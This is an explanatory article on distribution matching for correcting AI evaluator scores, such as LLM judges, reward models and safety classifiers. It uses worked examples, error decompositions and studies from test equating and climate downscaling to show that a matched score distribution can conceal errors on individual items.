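# Distribution Matching in AI Evaluation: When Corrected Scores Hide Individual Errors

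## Evaluators, their score distributions and the corrections applied to them

In automated evaluation, one computer system scores the output or internal activity of another. An *evaluator* is any automatic system that assigns a score or label to an item, such as a language model that grades answers. The *reference label* is the value the evaluator ought to reproduce for that item, such as a human rating. People use evaluators because reference labels are slow and expensive to collect. Evaluators' scores are often consistently too high or too low, or confined to a narrow range, so many pipelines correct them before anyone reads the results. Many of these corrections are forms of *distribution matching*, which changes the scores so that their *marginal distribution* (how often each score occurs, ignoring which item received it) resembles that of the reference labels.

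The most familiar evaluator is the *judge model*, a language model that grades text against a written rubric. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) used GPT-5 and three other models to grade summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The reference label was the score human raters gave the same summary.

A *reward model* turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. They then use it to train a chatbot or for *best-of-N*, which means generating N answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

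A safety classifier labels content as harmful or harmless. *Rating the Raters* (2026) studies nine language models that do this for hate speech, using human annotations as the reference.

The fourth case comes from interpretability research, which tries to describe in words what the units inside a network respond to. A *latent* is one unit of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, which researchers train to re-express a network's activity in units that rarely fire. A *simulator* is a language model that predicts how strongly a neuron or latent fires on a text, given only an explanation of that neuron or latent. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) asked Llama 3 Instruct 8B for a number from zero to ten and averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The reference label is the true activation, which takes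 little computation to obtain.

### The same scores on different items

Suppose an evaluator grades ten answers from 1 to 5, and human ratings exist for all ten.

| Item | Reference label | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 5 |
| F | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 2 |
| H | 4 | 3 |
| I | 4 | 4 |
| J | 5 | 3 |

Both columns hold one 1, two 2s, four 3s, two 4s and one 5, so their averages and histograms are identical and distribution matching could not bring them any closer. Yet the evaluator matches the reference label on only three items, and it gives the worst answer a 4. *Item-level error*, the disagreement on particular items, averages 1.2 points, whereas an evaluator that returned 3 every time would average only 0.8. The *association* between the columns, meaning the extent to which higher evaluator scores go with higher reference labels,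 is zero when measured by correlation.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a score of 4 or 5 means "harmful", the *prevalence*, the true share of positive items, is 30%, and the evaluator also flags 30%. But it flags A, E and I, while the harmful items are H, I and J. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true positives it flags, is one in three. Its *specificity*, the share of true negatives it leaves unflagged, is five in seven.

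Randomly assigning the reference labels to items would produce columns much like the evaluator's. A *shuffle control* similarly reassigns scores, explanations or inputs to the wrong items, then reruns the evaluation to see what the metric gives when no item-level information is left. If the result still looks good, the metric was measuring the distribution.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, argues for reporting separately whether an evaluator gets the average, the individual items, and the shape of the distribution right. An evaluator that always returns the average gets only the average right. The ten-item evaluator gets only the average and the shape right.

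Anyone using a corrected score needs to know whether it is evidence about individual items or only about totals. Evidence about totals is enough for a dashboard that tracks the average quality of a chatbot's answers, but best-of-N selection and content filters need evidence about individual items.

### Why people correct scores

One good reason to correct scores is that judges differ a lot in how harshly they mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe 189 points below. The models' correlations with the human marks did not reveal this difference, since they all lay between .47 and .56. Noise in the human marks probably explains part of why the correlations were not higher. On English essays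 marked by two trained raters, the best judges' correlations with one rater were .51 to .69, compared with .62 to .77 between the two raters.

The offset matters when someone uses the scores as absolute values. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge failed 56% of all essays when the human marks would have passed them. Sunkavalli estimated the judge's average offset from 100 human-marked essays and removed it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, while wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The correction greatly improved the overall pass rate, but about a quarter of the essays still received the wrong result.

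Some evaluators are lenient, such as the grader in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which gave systematically higher scores than trained human raters. The spread of scores can also be wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares code that a decompiler reconstructed from a compiled program with versions that a language model had cleaned up. A judge model ranked the results much as a human rater did, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but its scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large. With one rater and 20 pairs, it is hard to know whether the judge or the human was inaccurate. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judge ratings were high overall and bunched together, with frequent ties between better and worse answers.

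For reward models the scale is arbitrary from the start. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Adding 100 to every reward leaves every comparison unchanged, so the training data do not determine where zero lies. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still need rescaling before their scores are compared. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) resolves the same ambiguity in its estimates of the hidden quality scores behind a judge's ratings by setting one cut-off to zero.

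Classifiers and simulators tend to overpredict. All nine models in *Rating the Raters* flagged content more readily than the median human rater, and the obvious correction is a higher cut-off. The simulator in Paulo and Belrose overpredicted high activations by multiple orders of magnitude. This happened because its predictions were averages over the numbers from zero to ten, which are almost never exactly zero, whereas only 32 of the transcoder's 32,768 latents are active on any given token (a word or part of a word).

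### The corrections

Write *x* for the evaluator's raw score, *y* for the reference label and *g(x)* for the corrected score.

*Affine rescaling* multiplies every score by a constant and adds another, usually to match a mean and a spread:

$$g(x) = m_y + \frac{s_y}{s_x}\,(x - m_x)$$

Linear equating converts a score on one scale to the score that is the same number of standard deviations from the mean on another. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, Kolen (1988) gives an example of two exam forms, one with a mean of 77 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 9. An 87 on the first form becomes an 81 on the scale of the second, and a 67 becomes a 63. The simplest version of this correction removes a judge's average offset without changing the spread of the scores.

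*Quantile normalization* replaces each score by the reference value at the same percentile:

$$g(x) = F_y^{-1}\big(F_x(x)\big)$$

*F* is the share of scores at or below a given value. On a 40-item mathematics test in Kolen, a 20 on one form had the same percentile rank as roughly a 17 on the other, so the correction changes the 20 to a 17. With continuous scores, this makes the two marginal distributions identical. On a five-point scale, they may only come close, because all items with the same raw score get the same corrected score.

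The two sets of scores do not have to come from the same items, but both sets must be large enough. Paulo and Belrose fitted a separate map for each latent, using true activations from 10 million tokens but simulator predictions from only 10,000 contexts. The quality of the map depended strongly on the number of predictions, which were more expensive to produce than the activations.

*Base-rate thresholding* chooses a classifier's cut-off *t* so that the share of items it flags equals a known or assumed rate *π*:

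$$t = F_x^{-1}(1-\pi), \qquad \text{flag the item if } x > t$$

Setting a cut-off by distribution matching requires no labelled items, only a rate from another source, such as an earlier human audit. An error in that rate makes the cut-off wrong.

An *anchor set* is the small set of items with reference labels used to fit a correction. Affine rescaling and quantile normalization use only the distribution of these labels, so shuffling the labels among the anchor items would produce the same correction. Shuffling would change a fit to paired labels, which depends on which label goes with which score.

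Linear regression shows the difference most clearly. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) compares its formula with that of affine rescaling, and the only change is that regression multiplies the slope by the correlation between *x* and *y*. For the ten items above, affine rescaling leaves every score unchanged, while regression returns 3 for every item because the correlation is zero. This is the appropriate result for an evaluator that can't tell the items apart.

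Three other paired fits are common. *Platt scaling* passes the score through an S-shaped curve and reads the result as the probability of a positive label:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

*Isotonic regression* assumes no particular curve. It looks for the function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error on the anchor set:

$$g = \arg\min_{g \text{ non-decreasing}} \sum_i \big(y_i - g(x_i)\big)^2$$

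*Temperature scaling* corrects a classifier's confidence. It divides the raw outputs *z* for the possible classes by one fitted positive number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

| Correction | Data it needs | Can it change the order of items? |
|---|---|---|
| Affine rescaling | Mean and spread of both sets; no pairs | No, if the multiplier is positive |
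| Quantile normalization | Enough scores in both sets to estimate percentiles; no pairs | No, but it can create ties |
| Base-rate thresholding | Unlabelled scores and a rate | No, but only two groups remain |
| Platt scaling | Score–label pairs | No, unless the fitted slope is negative, which reverses the whole order |
| Isotonic regression | Score–label pairs, preferably many | No, but it can create ties |
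| Temperature scaling | Labelled items and raw outputs for every class | Not with two classes; with more, the order by confidence can shift, though each item keeps its top class |
| Regression with extra features | Score–label pairs and further facts about each item | Yes |

Quantile normalization uses a map that never decreases, so no item can overtake another. The problem is that an answer the judge wrongly put on top stays there. Morandi warns that the method can give a low corrected score to an item with a high judge score, but this is too strong as a claim about order.

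Subasic and colleagues found that the median rank correlation with human scores, pooled over the methods and datasets they tried, was 0.494 both before and after correction. Some of their methods could reorder items, but even those did not change the figure.

Ranking the answers more accurately requires information that the score does not contain. Maia Polo and colleagues add features such as an answer's length or sentiment to a regression fitted to human ratings. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) adds a numerical representation of the judge's written evaluation. Two answers that both got a 4 can then receive different corrected scores, whereas a function of the score alone would give both the same corrected score.

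### Where quantile matching comes from

Quantile normalization is about a century old and is called the *equipercentile method* in educational testing. Moses traces the origins of test equating to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War, which had several forms to prevent cheating. In 1922 Otis and Thorndike recommended the linear formula for putting scores on a common scale, and in 1923 Kelley introduced the equipercentile method. The purpose of equating was to make scores fair for students who sit different forms of an exam, by adjusting for differences in difficulty between the forms.

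Test designers set conditions for equating two forms of a test. The forms should measure the same thing under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability, and the conversion should not depend on which group of people supplied the data. Moses states that equating does not reduce errors that arise when a particular person happens to do badly on particular questions.

The choice of group also matters. Kolen imagines a testing programme that rescales its February and August scores to the same average, although the August candidates are stronger. Candidates would have an advantage if they sat the test in February, and nobody could tell from the averages whether performance had changed. A laboratory that matches each new model's scores to one fixed reference distribution makes the same mistake, because every model then gets the same average.

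Two forms of an exam built to the same specification can be expected to rank people in much the same way, so matching their score distributions is most of what is needed to make their scores comparable. A judge model and a human marker may not rank essays so similarly. Where their scores correlate at about .5, as on the ENEM essays, a matched score for a single essay needs separate evidence to support it.

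## What matching a distribution can and cannot improve

People usually judge a correction by comparing the average error before and after it. Distribution matching often reduces this error a lot, even if the scores contain no information about the items.

### Splitting the squared error

Take a set of items with evaluator scores *x* and reference labels *y*. Their averages are $m_x$ and $m_y$, their spreads (standard deviations) are $s_x$ and $s_y$, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $(x-y)^2$. The average of any squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance, so

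$$\text{MSE} = (m_x-m_y)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(x-y)$$

The variance of the difference is $s_x^2+s_y^2-2\rho s_xs_y$, which is the same as $(s_x-s_y)^2+2s_xs_y(1-\rho)$. Therefore

$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{(m_x-m_y)^2}_{\text{offset}} + \underbrace{(s_x-s_y)^2}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{2s_xs_y(1-\rho)}_{\text{association}}$$

This holds exactly for any set of paired numbers. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) applied a split of this kind to hydrological models in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*.

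Affine rescaling reduces the offset and spread terms to zero without changing *ρ*. Quantile normalization also removes both terms, but it can change *ρ* slightly because it is nonlinear.

Suppose a judge's scores are random numbers with the same standard deviation as the human ratings, 1 point, but an average 1.5 points too high. The mean squared error is 4.25, of which 2.25 comes from the offset and 2 from the lack of any association between the scores and the ratings. Subtracting 1.5 from every score reduces the error by 53%, to 2, but the scores still don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. Giving every answer the average human rating would have produced an error of 1.

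Matching can also increase the error. The association term contains $s_x$, so it grows when a correction stretches scores that were bunched together, as judge ratings often are. Suppose a judge's scores have the right average, a correlation of 0.5 with the human ratings, and half their spread. With a human spread of 1, the judge's error is 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 before matching and 1.00 after. Stretching the scores to match the human spread raises the error whenever the ratio $s_x/s_y$ lies between $2\rho-1$ and 1. For a judge with a correlation of 0.5 or less, this includes every case in which the judge's scores are less spread out than the human ratings.

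In *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, Thorpe and colleagues (2013) warn that a forecasting system can have a smaller error, regardless of its real skill, if the weather it predicts varies too little. ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

### Matched scores against a constant

Once the averages agree and both spreads equal *s*, the error is $2s^2(1-\rho)$. Always answering the average gives $s^2$. The best linear prediction, which regression finds, shrinks the scores until their spread is only $\rho s$, and its error is $s^2(1-\rho^2)$. With *s* = 1:

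| Correlation *ρ* | Matched scores | Best linear prediction | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Matched scores beat the constant only when their correlation with the labels is above 0.5. If scores and labels are jointly normal, the same threshold applies to mean absolute error.

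The threshold is a standard result in forecasting. The *User guide to ECMWF forecast products* (Persson, 2015) correlates forecast and observed departures from the normal weather for the season. At a correlation of 50%, forecasts have the same error as the long-term average. According to the guide, forecasts at long range lose all connection to the actual weather but keep a realistic spread. Their squared error approaches twice that of the long-term average, so their root-mean-square error approaches a level 41% higher, since the square root of 2 is 1.41.

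Real forecasts fit the formula well. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface six days ahead, Thorpe and colleagues give a typical spread of 94 metres and an error of 53 metres. These values imply a correlation of 84%, and the measured correlation was 83%.

Another way to write the result is as a *skill score*, the fraction by which an evaluator reduces the squared error of always answering the average. US CLIVAR, an American climate research programme, recommends a version that Murphy published in 1988:

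$$\text{skill} = \rho^2 - \left(\rho-\frac{s_x}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{s_y}\right)^2$$

Matching turns the skill score into $2\rho-1$, which is negative when the correlation $\rho$ is below 0.5. Regression makes both penalties zero and leaves $\rho^2$, which is never negative. Hydrologists found the same $2\rho-1$ relation between skill and correlation in *On typical range, sensitivity, and normalization of Mean Squared Error* (2011) when they forced simulations to match the observed mean and variability.

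The ENEM essay judges' correlations of .47 to .56 are close to the threshold. Perfectly matched scores would have an error of 1.06 to 0.88 times the variance of the human marks, so for a single essay they would be about as accurate as giving every essay the average mark. Human raters don't predict each other perfectly either. On the English essays, one trained rater's matched marks would have an error of 0.76 to 0.46 times the variance of the other's. A low correlation therefore limits how well a judge predicts the available human marks, but the judge could be somewhat better at assessing true quality than the formula suggests.

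Regression is still not the right choice for every purpose. Suppose scores and labels are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and a company wants to know what share of answers lie more than one standard deviation above the average. The true share is 15.9%. Regression pulls the scores towards the average and gives 2.3%, while matched scores give the correct figure. ECMWF similarly considers reduced variation bad in a weather model but good in a processed forecast that tells a user the single most likely value.

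### The dispute over inflation in climate research

Climate researchers have long argued about this choice. Global climate models are too coarse to predict rainfall in one valley, so researchers estimate local weather from the large-scale pattern, which is called *statistical downscaling*. Regression gives the estimates with the smallest squared error, but they vary less than real local weather because the large-scale pattern only partly determines it. Some researchers therefore multiplied the estimates by a constant to match the real variance, a form of affine rescaling they called *inflation*.

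Von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*, argued that inflation wrongly attributes all local variation to the large-scale pattern and showed that it increases the squared error. If both variables have variance 1 and the regression slope is *a*, inflation raises the error from $1-a^2$ to $(1-a)^2+(1-a^2)=2(1-a)$. The slope equals the correlation here, so this is the formula for matched scores.

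Von Storch's alternative was to add random noise to the regression predictions. This increases squared error even more than inflation does. With a correlation of 0.5, the error is 0.75 for plain regression, 1.00 for inflated predictions and 1.50 for noisy ones. However, the noise produces a plausible series of local weather in which the link to the large-scale pattern is as weak as in reality, whereas inflation makes that link perfect. Someone who simulates a population of human ratings could use noise in the same way, but nobody should use it to grade a particular essay.

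Quantile mapping, the climate researchers' name for quantile normalization, has the same problem. In *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*, Maraun (2013) mapped simulated daily rainfall for one 25-kilometre grid box in the Harz Mountains of Germany separately onto the records of 20 rain gauges inside the box. The mapped rainfall had exactly the right distribution at every gauge. But on days with heavy simulated rain, the mapping produced heavy rain at all 20 gauges, while real downpours are local. The average over the gauges was roughly 30% too high in extreme events, and the whole area was dry on too many days.

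Matching corrects the distribution of the scores it was fitted on, but the distribution of group averages can still be wrong. This matters even to people who use evaluators only for totals. For example, if a judge makes the same mistake on every answer in one topic, matching the histogram for the whole test set won't correct the topic averages.

Maraun also found that the mapping exaggerated trends. At one gauge, it raised the highest simulated winter maxima by about 80% and lower ones by about 30%. The high values came early in the series, so the decline over the following decades became 86% steeper in relative terms. Similarly, a laboratory that stretches a judge's scores also stretches the difference between two chatbots' average scores. At a correlation of *ρ*, the stretched difference is 1/*ρ* times the difference regression would give, so a correlation of 0.5 doubles it.

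The climate researcher Bürger objected that Maraun wrongly assumed local trends must follow large-scale ones, and defended inflation over the use of noise. Maraun answered in *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"* (2014) that regression can represent local trends by using a different slope for each place, while inflation multiplies any trend by a factor with no physical basis. Maraun's argument is stronger, since the inflation factor depends only on how much variation the predictor fails to explain. The practice continued, and Maraun and colleagues (2017) wrote that many researchers consider bias correction necessary and that it is prone to misuse.

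### Why a matched histogram is no evidence about items

Suppose someone shuffles an evaluator's scores among the items. The average, the spread and the histogram stay the same, so any metric computed from the two histograms alone must stay the same too. If *D* is such a metric, then for every reordering *π* of the items

$$D(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)};\;y_1,\dots,y_n) = D(x_1,\dots,x_n;\;y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

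There are 37,800 ways to assign the same set of scores to the ten graded answers in the earlier example. One gives every answer its reference label. Another reverses the scale, so the worst answer gets a 5 and the best gets a 1. All 37,800 match the reference histogram perfectly, so comparing histograms can't distinguish between them.

For some purposes, people want a measure that doesn't depend on which item got which score. *Quantification* is the task of estimating how common each class is in a set of items, and it doesn't require classifying each item. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (Sebastiani, 2018) gives the example of an analyst who wants to know what share of tweets about a political candidate are positive and has little interest in any single tweet. The paper argues that an error measure for this task should be zero if and only if the estimated distribution equals the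 true one. Any measure that meets this condition gives the shuffled scores an error of zero.

Agreement between the histograms means even less after a correction, because the correction produced it. Quantile normalization would make even random numbers match the target distribution on the data used for fitting.

The difference between the score and label histograms sets a minimum for the average error on individual items. The *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, sorts the scores and labels from lowest to highest, pairs them in that order, and averages the gaps. No other way of assigning the same scores to the items gives a smaller mean absolute error, so if the distance is 0.5, the scores must be wrong by at least 0.5 on average. If the distance is zero, the average error could still be anywhere from zero to the error produced by pairing the highest scores with the lowest labels.

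### Which metrics a correction can change

The table sorts common metrics by two properties: whether shuffling the scores among the items would generally change them, and what matching does to them. *Exact match* is the share of items whose score equals the label. Pearson correlation is the *ρ* used above, and Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement on labels beyond what chance would produce:

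$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the evaluator assigned its labels at random, in the same proportions.

| Metric | Does shuffling change it? | Effect of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | No | Falls to zero |
| Wasserstein distance | No | Falls to zero with quantile normalization of continuous scores; affine rescaling leaves differences in shape |
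| Mean absolute error | Yes | Can fall or rise |
| Exact match | Yes | Can rise or fall |
| Pearson correlation | Yes | None with affine rescaling; can shift with quantile normalization |
| Spearman correlation | Yes | None, except through ties |
| AUROC | Yes | None, except through ties |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes | Can rise or fall |

Mean absolute error and exact match are the most misleading metrics. Both depend on which item got which score, so people take an improvement as evidence about individual items, but matching can improve both without any information about the items. Among the ten graded answers, randomly assigning the right set of scores matches the label 26% of the time on average. The evaluator in the example matched 30%, and always answering 3 matches 40%. Kappa is safer because it stays around zero for random scores wherever the cut-off lies, though it can rise after matching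 if the scores contain some information and the old cut-off was bad.

Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it can be perfect even when every prediction is far off. *Artificial Skill and Validation in Meteorological Forecasting* gives the example of observations 1, 2, 3 and so on, with predictions of 52, 54, 56. Rescaling easily corrects this kind of error, so a high correlation is a good sign in an evaluator whose scores will be rescaled, but it doesn't justify using the raw scores. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group on weather forecasting, lists bias, association and accuracy as separate attributes of a forecast.

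Quantile normalization damages a ranking only by creating ties. If 60% of human ratings are 4s, normalization gives a 4 to every answer in a band that covers 60% of the judge's scores. A judge that scored three of these answers 61, 68 and 74 out of 100 may have ranked them correctly, but best-of-N can then only pick among them at random. Maraun's correction had the same effect on light rain in the Harz Mountains. The model simulated too many days with drizzle, and the correction turned most of them into completely dry days, regardless of the simulated amount. When both a ranking and a realistic distribution are needed, it is better to rank by the raw scores.

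### When errors cancel

With yes-or-no labels, counting can show the difference between getting the total right and getting each item right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful and a classifier's cut-off is set so that it flags exactly 100. The table compares random flags (average figures), a good classifier and a classifier that flags nothing.

| | Random flags | Good classifier | No flags |
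|---|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmful messages caught | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful messages missed | 90 | 20 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 96% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

Random flags reproduce the base rate perfectly but are only 82% accurate, while flagging nothing is 90% accurate. A classifier whose threshold is set to match the base rate has to catch more than half of the harmful messages to be more accurate than flagging nothing.

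Sebastiani states the general point in terms of false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). The quality of a classification depends on their sum, FP + FN, while the quality of a count depends on their difference, |FP − FN|. Random flags and the good classifier both have a difference of zero, but the sum is 180 for random flags and 40 for the good classifier. Base-rate thresholding makes the difference zero if the assumed rate is right, but the sum can still be as large as the sizes of the two groups allow.

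Dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data*, give a less extreme example with 1,000 positive and 500 negative items. The classifier misses 170 positives and wrongly flags 170 negatives, so its count of 1,000 positives is exactly right, although its accuracy is only 77%.

The count is right by luck, because the errors cancel at this prevalence and at no other. The classifier flags 83% of positives and 34% of negatives. If only 10% of the items were positive, it would flag

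$$0.10\times0.83+0.90\times0.34=0.389$$

or 39% of them, nearly four times too many. Known error rates allow a correction of the total, though not of the individual flags.

Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, examined attempts to train classifiers to produce correct counts without such a correction. This can work in principle if the count is right on the training data and the prevalence hardly changes afterwards, which Tasche considers a rather limited use. One proposal explicitly required good classification as well as a correct count, which seems necessary because random flags can also produce a correct count.

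### Calibration without resolution

Some evaluators return a probability instead of a label. They are *calibrated* if events they give a 20% probability happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is much weaker than a guarantee about individual items.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of probability forecasts, with outcomes coded as 0 or 1. Group the items by forecast, so that group *k* has $n_k$ of the *N* items, a forecast of $p_k$ and an observed rate of $o_k$. If *π* is the overall rate, the score splits into

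$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\pi)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

*Resolution* measures how far the evaluator separates items into groups with different rates. *Uncertainty* depends only on the data.

An evaluator that gives each of the 1,000 messages a 10% chance of being harmful is perfectly calibrated. All messages fall into one group, so resolution is zero and the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.09. The forecasts can't help anyone decide which messages to remove. Such forecasts can arise without deliberate correction. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, note that when the input carries no information about the class, a probabilistic classifier returns the prevalence in its training data.

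The good classifier from the table could assign probabilities of 80% to flagged messages and 2.2% to the rest, which are the actual rates in the two groups. It would then be as well calibrated as the constant forecast, but its resolution of 0.054 would give it a Brier score of 0.036, compared with 0.09 for the constant. If it used its flags as probabilities of 1 and 0, it would score 0.040, while random flags would score 0.18, twice as much as the constant. These results follow from the same formulas as before, since the variance of the labels is 0.09 and an evaluator's kappa equals the correlation when it flags the right share of items.

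The harm from matching is especially clear for rare events. In the reply to Bürger, Maraun simulated 100,000 pairs of predictors and outcomes and tested how well different forecasts identify outcomes in the top 5%. The inflated forecast exceeds that threshold 5% of the time, the same share that a base-rate threshold would flag. Maraun compared its Brier score with that of a constant 5% forecast, so zero means no improvement and negative values mean a worse forecast.

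| Correlation | Inflated forecast, yes or no | Probability from the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Even at a correlation of 0.7, higher than most of the judges discussed so far achieved, the inflated forecast does worse than the constant. Its skill of −0.28 implies that it catches only about two in five of the extreme outcomes and that three in five of its alarms are false. The regression probabilities use the same predictor but do better than the constant at every correlation in the table, because they stay low when the evidence is weak.

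## Choosing a correction for a judge model's scores

A team with a biased judge model and some human ratings has to choose between distribution matching and a paired fit. Both can use the same anchor set, but only the paired fit matches each judge score, such as 3, 4 or 5, with the human ratings of the answers that received it.

### One histogram, three different judges

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers and gives 10 of them a 3, 40 a 4 and 50 a 5. Human raters give 10 answers a 1, 40 a 3 and 50 a 5. Quantile normalization changes the judge's 3s to 1s and its 4s to 3s, and leaves the 5s alone. It does this no matter which answers received those scores.

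The simplest paired fit replaces each judge score with the average human rating of the answers that got it. Isotonic regression gives the same result as long as those averages don't fall when the judge's score rises. If the judge ranks the answers perfectly, the averages are 1, 3 and 5, so the paired fit and quantile normalization agree. If the judge's scores are unrelated to quality, the answers at each score have the same mix of human ratings, which averages 3.8. Quantile normalization would still give these answers a full range of plausible grades, but the paired fit gives every answer a 3.8, so anyone who looks at the output can see that the judge is useless.

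The table also includes a judge with a correlation of 0.45. Answers it scored 3 received an average human score of 2.6, those it scored 4 averaged 3.4, and those it scored 5 averaged 4.4.

| | Perfect ranking | Correlation 0.45 | No association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile normalization turns 3, 4, 5 into | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| The paired fit turns 3, 4, 5 into | 1, 3, 5 | 2.6, 3.4, 4.4 | 3.8, 3.8, 3.8 |
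| Exact match, raw scores | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| Exact match, quantile normalization | 100% | 64% | 42% |
| Squared error, raw scores | 0.80 | 1.76 | 2.56 |
| Squared error, quantile normalization | 0 | 1.92 | 3.52 |
| Squared error, paired fit | 0 | 1.40 | 1.76 |

Quantile normalization raises the useless judge's exact-match rate from 29% to 42%, which is still below the 50% it would get by always answering 5. The increase would look like a success in most reports.

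### A comparison of 17 corrections

Subasic and colleagues tested 17 corrections on five datasets in which humans had rated summaries, chatbot answers or dialogue on a five-point scale. Four judge models produced about 62,600 scores. For each combination of dataset, rated attribute and judge, the team set aside 30% of the data and measured every method's error only on that portion. They ran each setup three times.

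The proposed method, *streaming quantile matching*, is quantile normalization that updates as human ratings arrive. It keeps separate running counts of how often the judge and the humans have given each score. Each anchor pairs a judge score with a human score, but the method uses only the two sets of counts.

The table shows the median over the held-out groups for this method and four paired fits. The raw values follow from the improvements the paper reports. The nearest-anchor method averages the human ratings of the anchors whose judge scores are closest to the new score.

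| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Nearest anchors | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |

Streaming quantile matching reduced the absolute error by about 31% and ranked first overall. Its lead over several paired fits is small on the metrics that depend on individual answers. It is clearly ahead only on Wasserstein distance, partly because a quantile map minimizes this distance on the data used for fitting.

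According to one caption in the paper, the corrected results come from each method's best checkpoint. If the medians do too, the streaming methods had many chances to score well on the held-out answers, while methods fitted once had only one. The authors partly address this concern by showing that streaming quantile matching still beats isotonic regression when both use all the fitting data.

The median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for answers in Indian languages. Matching the judges' scores to the human distribution changed the correlations by no more than about 0.005.

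### The missing constant

Subasic and colleagues don't report how well a constant score would have done. This makes the 31% hard to interpret, because a correction can achieve much of it by learning which scores humans tend to give, without using the judge.

SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, shows how much this can matter. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports the distribution of human ratings for each of the dataset's four attributes, which is enough to calculate the results of giving every summary the same score. The last column shows how often scores drawn at random from the human distribution would match the human scores.

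| Attribute | Best constant | Its mean absolute error | Its exact match | Exact match of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 | 0.33 | 89% | 80% |
| Fluency | 5 | 0.24 | 88% | 78% |
| Relevance | 4 | 0.65 | 44% | 32% |
| Coherence | 3 | 0.94 | 36% | 25% |

In its best group, streaming quantile matching reached an exact match of 91% and an error of 0.19. The paper doesn't identify that group, but if it was consistency or fluency, the method barely beat scoring every output 5.

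The formula can produce a constant score of 5 even from a judge whose scores carry no information about the summaries. If a judge gives every summary a 4, then a 4 is at the 100th percentile of its scores, and the formula converts it to the highest human score, a 5. These corrected scores match the human scores for consistency 89% of the time.

*ReFeR* (2024) also notes the problem with this dataset. It counts roughly 1,300 of the 1,600 summaries with a consistency score of 5 and 1,100 with a fluency score of 5, somewhat fewer than the percentages above imply. It warns that small judges that give everything high scores can look good on SummEval, and rejects the dataset as a benchmark for its own methods.

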